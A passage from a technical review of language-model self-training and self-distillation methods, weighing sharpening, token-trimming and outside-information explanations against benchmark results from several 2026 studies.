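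Training on true answers still worked better. On 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. Most of the gain from majority-vote training therefore came from making single answers match the vote the model could already produce, as the sharpening view predicts.

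The same sharing of parameters can cause collapse. He and colleagues found that training for 600 steps was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while larger sets of 512 or more led to collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which each of N problems has two answers and a logit z_i = u_i + λv. The parameter u_i belongs to one problem, while v is a bias that affects them all, such as a general liking for one number. With votes over three samples, each logit changes on average at the rate

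(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems), where F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Here η is the step size and p is the probability corresponding to z. The first term pushes each problem towards its own more likely answer. If each answer is the more likely one for half the problems, the second term starts at zero, but random sampling soon produces a small imbalance. This shifts v, which shifts every vote slightly in the same direction and so shifts v further. The imbalance grows as long as the problems' more likely answers have probabilities below about 79%. With more problems, each u_i gets a smaller share of the training, so these probabilities stay below that level for longer and the shared bias has more time to become dominant.

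In Ding's simulations, collapse began when N exceeded about

2.6 / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F and a is the size of the starting logits. For λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 500 problems if the favourite answers start at 62%, and about 10,000 if they start at 75%. If they start above 79%, this kind of collapse never occurs in the model.

Ding then trained a small transformer with majority-vote rewards. Removing the shared direction from its output layer prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted individual runs poorly. Forecasts from the network's starting state underestimated collapse and were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

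Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with Ding's, because errors specific to each problem cancel, while an error common to many problems accumulates. Wilson and colleagues studied only the first 20 steps, when most errors were still specific to each problem. Even then, the errors from different steps were not quite independent. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the useful signal, and they added up slightly faster than independent errors would.

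In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the majority votes became steadily less accurate over longer runs, and then the model's performance dropped sharply. Performance remained stable when the researchers removed the wrong votes from training, but they needed the true answers to identify them. The stable version therefore no longer relied on the model's preferences alone.

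## The view that it trims unlikely tokens

At every step, a language model gives a little probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Each one is rarely sampled, but the chance of sampling at least one grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a program has 100 positions where only one token will do. If the model picks the right token 99% of the time at each position, it gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per position, it gets them all right 90% of the time. On the trimming view, self-distillation helps because truncated sampling leaves unlikely tokens out of the training text, so the student learns to avoid them. This could explain why a student improves when it starts as a copy of its teacher and trains on answers that nobody has checked or selected.

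### Simple self-distillation

The main evidence is the Apple experiment from April 2026, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of six models on its own unchecked programs, a method they call simple self-distillation. All six improved their pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench v6, with gains from 2.1 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking to 12.9 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. On an older set of 374 problems, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 11.4 points.

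Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved most on the harder problems in LiveCodeBench v6:

| Difficulty | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 46.8% | 61.0% | 56.8% | 76.4% |
| Hard | 18.3% | 33.6% | 31.1% | 54.1% |

Sharpening does not fit the large gains at pass@5 well.

Outside competitive programming, the two 30B models changed by only about two points in either direction. Some smaller models got worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a US math competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell programs. Llama-3.1-8B's AIME score fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number.

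### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two types of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, such as the value that completes a comparison. At a fork, several tokens are good and lead to different solutions, such as a loop or a recursive call at the start of a function. A low temperature suits locks because it suppresses wrong tokens, while a high temperature suits forks because it lets the model try methods other than its first choice, which may be poor. The usual decoder applies one temperature to every position, so any setting is a compromise.

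Training can change locks and forks differently even when the sampling settings are the same everywhere. Take an invented lock where the right token has a probability of 95% and 100 wrong tokens share the other 5%. At an invented fork, four methods have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and 100 wrong tokens again share 5%. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues sampled the training text at a temperature of 1.6, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. They later decoded the student at 0.9 and the base model at its recommended 0.7, both with the same truncation. If the student fits its training target perfectly, these settings give:

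| | Lock: right token | Fork: method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Training target | 100% | 55% | 28% | 18% | 0% |
| Base model as decoded | 100% | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Student as decoded | 100% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

The training target has no wrong tokens at either position, and the methods that remain at the fork are closer in probability. Truncation already kept the base model from sampling wrong tokens at the lock, so the student's advantage is at the fork, where it tries the second method almost twice as often as the base model. If that method is the right one, the chance of finding it within five attempts rises from 61% to 85%.

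Measurements on the real model are consistent with this. As the decoding temperature rose, truncation still tended to leave the base model with a single token, while the student kept several. More exploration helps when the model's first choice is often wrong. This fits the large gains on hard problems but doesn't explain why accuracy also rose on easy ones.

Zhang and colleagues also built a small simulation in which a successful run has to pass a starting choice, one fork and three locks. With each model at its best temperature, the base model succeeds 8.3% of the time and the student 13.8%. The student's best temperature is about three times as high, because it is less likely than the base model to choose a wrong token at a lock at the same temperature. The simulation favours their explanation by design, since each lock has a 25% chance of a wrong token and the most likely token at the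 start and at the fork is wrong.

### The three parts of the loss

The training loss at each position splits into three parts and a constant. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation, K the total probability that the student gives to S, and p the student's distribution rescaled within S. Let q be the training target and T the training temperature. Then

loss = −log K + (1 − T) H(p) + T · KL(q‖p_T) + constant,

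where p_T is p resampled at temperature T. H is the Rényi entropy of order α = 1/T,

H(p) = log(Σ p(i)^α) / (1 − α),

which is higher when p is more even.

The trimming term, −log K, falls as the student moves probability onto the surviving tokens. Every other token has a target of zero, so each update lowers its logit in proportion to its remaining probability. These reductions get smaller but never stop, because a softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly zero.

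The effect of the flattening term, (1 − T) H(p), depends on the temperature T. When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so the loss falls as the surviving tokens' probabilities become more equal. When T is below 1, the term sharpens the distribution.

The anchoring term, T · KL(q‖p_T), keeps the student close to the teacher's distribution over the tokens that survive trimming. It starts at zero because the student begins as a copy of the teacher, so the first updates come only from the trimming and flattening terms. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, those two terms are also zero, so training on the model's own samples changes nothing on average.

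At a lock, S may contain only one token, which leaves nothing to flatten. At a fork, flattening can spread probability among the tokens in S without bringing back those outside it. None of the terms depends on whether the program works, so the student improves only if the tokens outside S are mostly bad and some of the tokens in S to which the teacher gives less probability are good.

### Retuned decoding and gibberish data

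If the base model's only problem were a poor temperature, changing the temperature would recover the gain without training. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The student scored 11.8 points higher than the best of these. For the other three Qwen models, the student's lead over the best retuned base model was 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points. On 131 problems, 1.1 points is about one and a half problems.

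They argue that no decoder of the usual type could match the student at both locks and forks. One pass of temperature and truncation can only keep the base model's top-ranked tokens and scale the gaps between their log-probabilities by the same factor. But their theory also implies that a decoder with two passes could match a perfectly fitted student. That student's probabilities are the base model's after the training settings have been applied, so a decoder could apply the training settings to the base model, then the evaluation settings to the result, and behave exactly like the student. In the simulation, where the student is a perfect fit, this decoder would also succeed 13.8% of the time. The temperature sweep did not include it, so the gain may not need training.

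In another test, the researchers set the training temperature to 2 and turned truncation off. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and some began as sensible Python and then turned into gibberish in several languages. Training on these outputs still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%, and its pass@5 rose to 64.0%. The 48.1% is the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and decoding temperature, compared on the test problems, but 62 of the 100 beat the base model. Correct programs in the training data are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the gain.

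This result is weaker evidence for trimming. Without truncation, S contains every token, so the trimming term disappears, and a training temperature of 2 makes unlikely tokens more likely. The right token at the invented lock would have a target probability of only 30%. Truncation during decoding had to remove the wrong tokens because training had not, and the student did worse than the base model at decoding temperatures of 1.3 and 1.5. Before truncation, a perfectly fitted student decoded at a temperature of 0.9 would have the same probabilities as the base model at 1.8, so the theory gives no reason to expect training to beat retuning the base model's decoding here. Looser truncation may explain part of the difference, since the student used a top-p of 0.95 and the base model's recommended setting was 0.8.

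### When the model filters its own answers

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) found that training on unfiltered answers made a model worse at programming. They also started from questions without answers and used no outside teacher, but they had the model check its solutions before training on them. The model first guesses the question from the solution and compares its guess with the real one, then looks for factual or logical errors, and finally judges whether the solution is complete and correct. In the strictest version, it repeats each check five times and accepts a solution only if it passes every time.

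The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. For the filtered version, the model wrote eight solutions per question and applied the strictest checks.

| Test | Base model | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
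| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

Unfiltered training lowered scores only in programming, the subject in which the Apple models improved. Filtering helped in every row of the table, but with four solutions per question and a single round of checks, the programming scores still fell slightly below the base model's. On the two mathematics tests, a simpler filter that checked only whether each solution was correct raised the average by 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full set of checks.

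Filtering selects outputs by a self-reward, so the extra gain from it supports the sharpening view more than the trimming view. The gains in mathematics and science without filtering could come from altered sampling, but some are small. Three points on AIME 2026 is about one problem out of 30.

### Penalising unlikely tokens without a teacher

On-policy distillation trains a student model on text it generates. A teacher, often a larger model, scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) argue that much of the benefit comes from suppressing unlikely tokens, which doesn't require a teacher.

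They first examined how teachers scored Qwen3-1.7B's final answers to mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave 31% of the answers a score with the wrong sign, penalising a correct answer or rewarding an incorrect one. A 235-billion-parameter teacher did so for 51%, because it penalised almost every answer, right or wrong. Yet training only on responses with wrong-signed scores worked about as well as training only on the others.

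They then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of sampled tokens with the lowest probability under the student. This matched distillation from the smaller teacher. A fixed score of +0.2 on the same tokens made the model collapse within about 40 steps.

The effect depends on which tokens receive the penalty. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a single logit favours the first. If both receive a penalty of 0.5 whenever the model samples them, the average push on the logit is

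−0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0,

for the same reason that exact copying has no average effect. If only the less likely token receives the penalty, the average push is +0.12 towards the likelier one.

Ding and Zhang's final method, called OPSA, gives larger penalties at positions where the model is less certain. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Pass@32 doubled from 40% to 80%. But the researchers ran these tests with the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers, turned off. With thinking mode on, the model already scored 46.6% before OPSA training, with a pass@32 of 80%, so most of the gain restored an ability it already had. OPSA raised the thinking-mode score to 52.5%.

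Trimming the tail doesn't seem enough to produce the gain. When Ding and Zhang penalised only the least likely 10% of tokens, almost none of which were the model's first choice, the method worked much worse than with 20%, 30% or 40%. When they excluded forks where words such as "wait" were among the leading options, most of the gain disappeared. They conclude that the penalty spreads probability more evenly among the good options at forks. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, because when every leading option at a fork receives the same penalty, the pushes cancel on average.

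### Why the results differ

Sampling temperature is one likely reason for the conflicting results on programming. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, which at the invented fork gives a target of 74%, 19% and 8% for the first three methods. This target is sharper than the base model's distribution, whereas the Apple settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct make the fork flatter. But temperature cannot be the whole reason, because Llama-3.1-8B also trained on text sampled at 0.8 in the Apple study and gained 3.5 points.

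The number of passes through the data may also matter. Each of a model's own samples pushes it in some direction, and these pushes cancel out only over many fresh samples, so a student that sees the same answer repeatedly moves towards that answer. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) separated this effect from truncation. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own short answers to 3,000 trivia questions. With two passes per round and a top-p of 0.95, the entropy of its answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Turning off truncation slowed the fall, and making only one pass instead slowed it more. With both changes, the entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, although the researchers ran this version only once.

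In the Apple study, the instruct models trained for about eight passes through their programs and gained between 3.5 and 12.9 points, while the reasoning models trained for about one pass and gained between 2.1 and 5.3. Repetition may have contributed to the instruct models' larger gains, though other settings differed too. The three-part loss does not account for repetition. With one solution per question, Lee and Liang's training would have made about 28 passes through the programming data, compared with about five for mathematics. Repetition could therefore have worsened their unfiltered programming result, although the filtered programs still helped after at least as many passes.

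Accuracy did not improve in the trivia experiment, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But Sumit and colleagues measured it on separate multiple-choice questions by checking which option scored highest. Removing the tail of a distribution doesn't change its top option, so this test could not have detected the benefit that trimming is supposed to bring to long answers.

Subject matter alone doesn't explain the pattern. Programs contain many locks and should benefit most from trimming, yet programming was the only subject in which Lee and Liang's unfiltered training did harm. How difficult a problem is for the model may matter more. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, identified 22 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three forms of self-training improved the model on at most two of them, while distillation from a stronger model improved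 it on between 8 and 11. The hard problems in the Apple study were less difficult for the base model, which had a 31.1% chance of solving one within five attempts.

Some reported gains also depend on how researchers run the base model. The Apple researchers evaluated GPT-OSS-20B without truncation before training but with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95 afterwards, so the change in settings may account for part of its 5.3-point gain. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 improved Qwen3-1.7B's score on competition mathematics from 34.0% to 38.1% without any self-distillation. The self-distilled version scored 35.3% and 36.7% at those temperatures, so the original model achieved the best result. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method in which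 the teacher sees a reference solution, and attributes much of the gain to the teacher having thinking mode on while the student had it off.

The result for Qwen3-30B-Instruct is harder to attribute to a weak baseline, because an 11.8-point advantage remained after the temperature sweep. Decoding could still explain it if a different truncation rule, such as the two-pass decoder, raised the untrained model to the same score.

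## The view that outside information enters unnoticed

Many methods called self-distillation give the model something it did not produce, such as a worked solution, an error message, a test that separates right answers from wrong ones, or a set of problems chosen to resemble the benchmark. Sceptics attribute the gains to these inputs. On this view, "self" means only that the teacher uses the model's own parameters, and the gains are consistent with the data-processing inequality because the loop is information-open in the sense of Li and colleagues.

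Sharpening and altered sampling improve answers only where the model's own preferences are good, but a correct solution points towards the right answer on every problem. So when a model improves a lot, it is reasonable to look first for an outside source that could have supplied the right answers.

Some outside inputs are easy to overlook. In the Apple study, nobody checked Qwen's programs, but people chose the problems it trained on, which were competitive programming problems like those in the benchmark. Information about the test can also enter when researchers use test scores to choose settings. For the student trained on gibberish, the researchers reported the best of 100 settings, a choice that conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, about the test problems. That is enough to inflate a score, but far too little to teach a model to program.

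### Context distillation

The methods with the most obvious outside input descend from context distillation, which dates from 2021 and trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. Suppose a company puts the same long instruction before every conversation. It can sample answers with the instruction included, delete the instruction from the records, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The model then tends to follow the instruction without seeing it. The training adds no new skill, since the model could already follow the instruction when given it, but the instruction's text came from outside the model and now affects its parameters.

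*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) names the 2022 version by Snell, Klein and Zhong as the closest forerunner to its method. In that version, the teacher generates the answers and the student learns them as hard labels. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) points out two later changes. The context is now specific to each problem instead of a fixed set of examples or guidelines, and training is on-policy, so the student learns from the teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Training only on the teacher's text gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

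Some methods still use fixed instructions. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Sang and colleagues in which the teacher receives only a request to be concise. The method shortened answers to a set of mathematics problems by 57% to 59%.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls these methods information-asymmetric because the teacher's input contains information the student's lacks. In ordinary on-policy distillation, both models get the same input, and the teacher is a stronger model.

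### The loss and one training step

Let x be a problem, c the privileged context, and y an answer that the student samples from x alone. The loss adds up the mismatch between teacher and student at each position t of that answer:

L(θ) = E[Σ D(π_T(· | x, c, y_<t), π_θ(· | x, y_<t))].

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, π_θ is the student, and π_T is the same network with c in its input. D is usually the forward or reverse KL divergence, or a mixture of the two. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, so the gradient changes only the student.

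Zhao and colleagues illustrate the two inputs with a calculus problem: find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt adds the reference solution, which finds f′(x) = 6x + 2 and then f′(2) = 14, and asks for a fresh solution to the same problem. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer. Suppose it derives f′(x) = 6x + 2 correctly but then forgets to add the 2, and writes f′(2) = 12.
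2. The training program places this answer after the teacher's prompt and runs the network over it once. The teacher writes nothing. It only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position of the student's answer.
3. At most positions the two sets of probabilities nearly agree, so there is little to learn. At the final number they differ. Say the student gave 14 a probability of 0.6 and 12 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02.
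4. With the loss KL(π_T‖π_θ), the update pushes each logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's. The logit for 14 goes up by 0.38 units and the logit for 12 goes down by 0.38.

The correct token gains probability even though the student didn't sample it, and training leaves the correct derivative earlier in the answer unchanged. Reinforcement learning corrects errors much less precisely. Its usual form for such problems, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers, marks each right or wrong, and compares each mark with the group's average. Every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty, including the tokens of the correct derivative. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

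If c were missing and the two copies otherwise ran in the same way, their probabilities would be identical and the initial loss would be zero, as Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* For the other direction of the KL divergence, the outside origin of the signal is visible in the formula. The student's update weights each token v by

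log[π(v | x, c, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t)],

which is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the context. In the example it is +0.49 for 14 and −3.0 for 12. Everything the student learns in the first step is therefore an effect of c on the model's predictions. Whether that effect consists of knowledge about the problem is a separate question.

### Three methods from January 2026

Zhao and colleagues call their method on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). They trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with reference solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

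| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD needed one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD was clearly more accurate only for the smallest model. For the other two, its advantage depends on picking the best checkpoint by its test scores, and at step 100 OPSD was slightly behind GRPO's best.

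*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), uses feedback in place of a reference solution. In its method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the student writes a program and a computer runs it. The teacher then receives any error message or failed test, plus another of the student's attempts at the same problem if one passed. In a small demonstration, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities dropped sharply only at the few tokens that made the range include n.

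Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6 before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also varied the feedback given to the teacher. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the test output, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both, so each kind of feedback helped. The successful attempts come from the model itself, but only the tests can identify them. An error message can provide much more information than a pass or fail verdict, which provides at most one bit.

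The outside input may even include feedback from another model. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses SDPO as a comparison method and has OpenAI's GPT-4o write critical feedback on the student's answers, although the teacher still has the student's parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues designed their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), to teach models new things without erasing what they had already learned. The teacher sees a demonstration, which is an expert's response to the same request. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 42% of the time without a demonstration and every time with one.

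Their second experiment is the best evidence for the sceptical view. They trained the model on questions about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

| Method | Answers correct in every detail | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
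| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Untrained model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without mentioning a particular disaster. The rise from 0% to 89% must come from the articles, so the model is learning from outside text. Self-distillation makes that learning more thorough and less damaging to other abilities. When Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train a model on three skills in turn, the model kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill soon after training moved on to the next.

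SDPO and SDFT both depend on how well the model uses its context, so outside information helps only if the model can already interpret it. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on one with 3 billion. On science questions, SDFT beat fine-tuning by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven points with 14 billion.

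### New problems instead of practised ones

In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues reran SDPO and OPSD with the original settings and stricter tests. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and evaluated on the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems, holding back half of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half of the problems out of training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 steps.

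| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO did improve the model on the problems it practised, and the programs it learned to write usually pass tests it has never encountered. But the model used the feedback to learn solutions to those particular problems and did not become better at programming in general. Training with GRPO used the same tests and did teach the model something general, so the fault lies in how SDPO uses the feedback.

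The pattern was similar in science. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of four science subjects and on tool use. Average accuracy on the trained subject rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. Training on any one science with SDPO lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. When the model trained on tool use, however, SDPO slightly raised accuracy on the other subjects and GRPO slightly lowered it.

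### Removing the solution

OPSD raises a different difficulty for the sceptic. Its teacher differs from its student in two ways: it sees the solution, and it runs in thinking mode while the student does not. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two. They removed the solution for some students, and for others replaced it with the solution to an unrelated problem. These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B:

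| Teacher during training | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking, correct solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking, unrelated solution | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Thinking, no solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Not thinking, correct solution | 64.6% | 19.5% |

A correct solution brought no advantage over an irrelevant one. Across all the models and settings tested, the correct solution gave the best average in only 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point. With the student's thinking off, the whole gain came from the teacher's thinking mode. Many students wrote out their reasoning and then produced the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open.

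So the student made almost no use of the outside information available in OPSD. The improvement came from a skill the model already had in one mode but lacked in the other, which fits the idea that self-training makes existing abilities easier to use. The solutions may still have been of some use, since ordinary fine-tuning on them raised the score with thinking off to 50.0%, but this result doesn't separate the knowledge in the solutions from their style.

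Zhang, Chow and colleagues looked for a smaller effect. They wrote six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 mathematics problems, keeping the final answer the same in all six. They then compared training in which the teacher was given one of these versions with training in which it was given no solution. The shortest version was only the answer (about 13 tokens), and the longest was a complete line of reasoning (about 4,900). After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no solution, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with either the bare answer or the complete reasoning, and 3.1 with a short, polished solution.

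Providing the polished solution thus added 1.3 points compared with providing nothing, a difference that is not statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added a clearer 2.0 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 every version of the training had left the model worse than it started. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, which calls such teachers "thinking switches".

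### Whether the teacher points towards higher accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect these methods to work. Let R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among all models, the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and closeness to the current model π is

π*(y) = π(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where β sets the weight on closeness and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 1 and the current model is right 30% of the time, π* is right 54% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration in its context behaves roughly like π*.

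Adhinarta and colleagues show what would follow. For this ideal teacher, log[π*(y)/π(y)] is R(y)/β minus a constant. The push from the constant averages to zero, for the same reason that exact copying changes nothing, which leaves

(1/β) Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y).

That is the gradient of expected accuracy, divided by β. A small step of self-distillation would then move the model in the direction that raises expected accuracy fastest, which researchers call the policy gradient.

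To test this, they measured the cosine between the training gradient and the policy gradient on unseen problems. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO's cosine was +0.12 in both mathematics and programming. The cosines for the six versions of OPSD were between −0.16 and −0.17 in mathematics, and SDPO's was −0.17 in programming. With Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, SDPO's cosines were close to zero and below GRPO's. The self-distillation gradients were also much less noisy than GRPO's, so more samples would not have improved their direction.

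The cosine shows that the teacher is far from ideal, but it poorly predicts where training ends up because it describes only a very small first step. OPSD with a thinking teacher greatly raised accuracy with thinking off despite a negative cosine. This was possible because training moved the model to a different style of answering, which a small step towards more correct short answers would not reach.

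### Why knowing the answer can make a bad teacher

A person who has read the solution to a puzzle can explain it without hesitation, but copying that manner doesn't help someone who hasn't solved it. Kim and colleagues measured this effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. They gave it 100 fairly hard mathematics problems and counted how often it used ten words that mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

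| What the model saw | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and solution with its full reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, initially 54.8%, fell only slightly, to 51.0%, when it had written those answers without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. Every training answer was correct in both cases, so the harm came from how the model had reached the answers, which taught it to write as if it had been given the solution.

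The problem also occurred with on-policy training. SDPO with a full solution cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO slightly improved it. To test whether the missing words were a cause or only a symptom, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten uncertainty words. Answers again became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the harm, but there may be other causes.

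Hübotter and colleagues reported shorter answers as a benefit. In one example, a model trained with GRPO used 5,549 tokens on a chemistry question, wrote "Wait" 25 times, reasoned in circles and got it wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two findings to the variety of the problems. The chemistry questions were of only six main types, so a model could learn a routine for each and had little need to check its work. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems with much shorter answers. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On unseen competition problems, it stayed below the base model even after training on the full set of 14,000. This matches the failure on new programming problems in the October reproduction.

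Models that already reason at length can lose the most accuracy. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and found relative drops in accuracy of up to 17%, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. The drop was larger when the teacher had more context that the student lacked. As a control, they used a larger model as the teacher. It improved the students when it was given only the problem, but giving it privileged context as well reversed those gains. The context itself was therefore harmful, whichever model supplied the probabilities.

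The length of the student's training answers also matters. In experiments by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, students trained with the same solutions improved when they practised short, direct answers but got worse when they practised long reasoning. The teacher discouraged words such as "wait" in both cases, and weakening the training signal at those words hardly changed how often the student used them, so suppressed doubt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

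### Reversing the signal

If knowing the solution makes a teacher favour the wrong tokens, doing the opposite of what the teacher recommends might help. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*. They computed the pointwise mutual information for each token of a student's answers. This value was strongly positive for words that follow easily once the solution is known, such as "Given" and "holds", and strongly negative for words that begin a reconsideration, such as "Wait" and "Maybe". Ordinary self-distillation rewards the first group and penalises the second.

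They added this signal to GRPO with either its usual sign or the sign reversed, and switched the reversed version off whenever the teacher became too certain. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 22.7% before training. It was 57.4% after training with GRPO alone, 30.6% with the usual signal added, and 65.7% with the reversed signal added. The reversed signal also improved on GRPO alone for the other four models, by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

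The result supports the diagnosis, but the reversed signal alone contains no preference for correct answers. That preference came from GRPO's rewards, which used the true answers. The reversal may have helped only by encouraging the model to explore more, in which case a teacher with an irrelevant solution might have worked as well. The shuffled solutions of Adhinarta and colleagues would be a suitable control.

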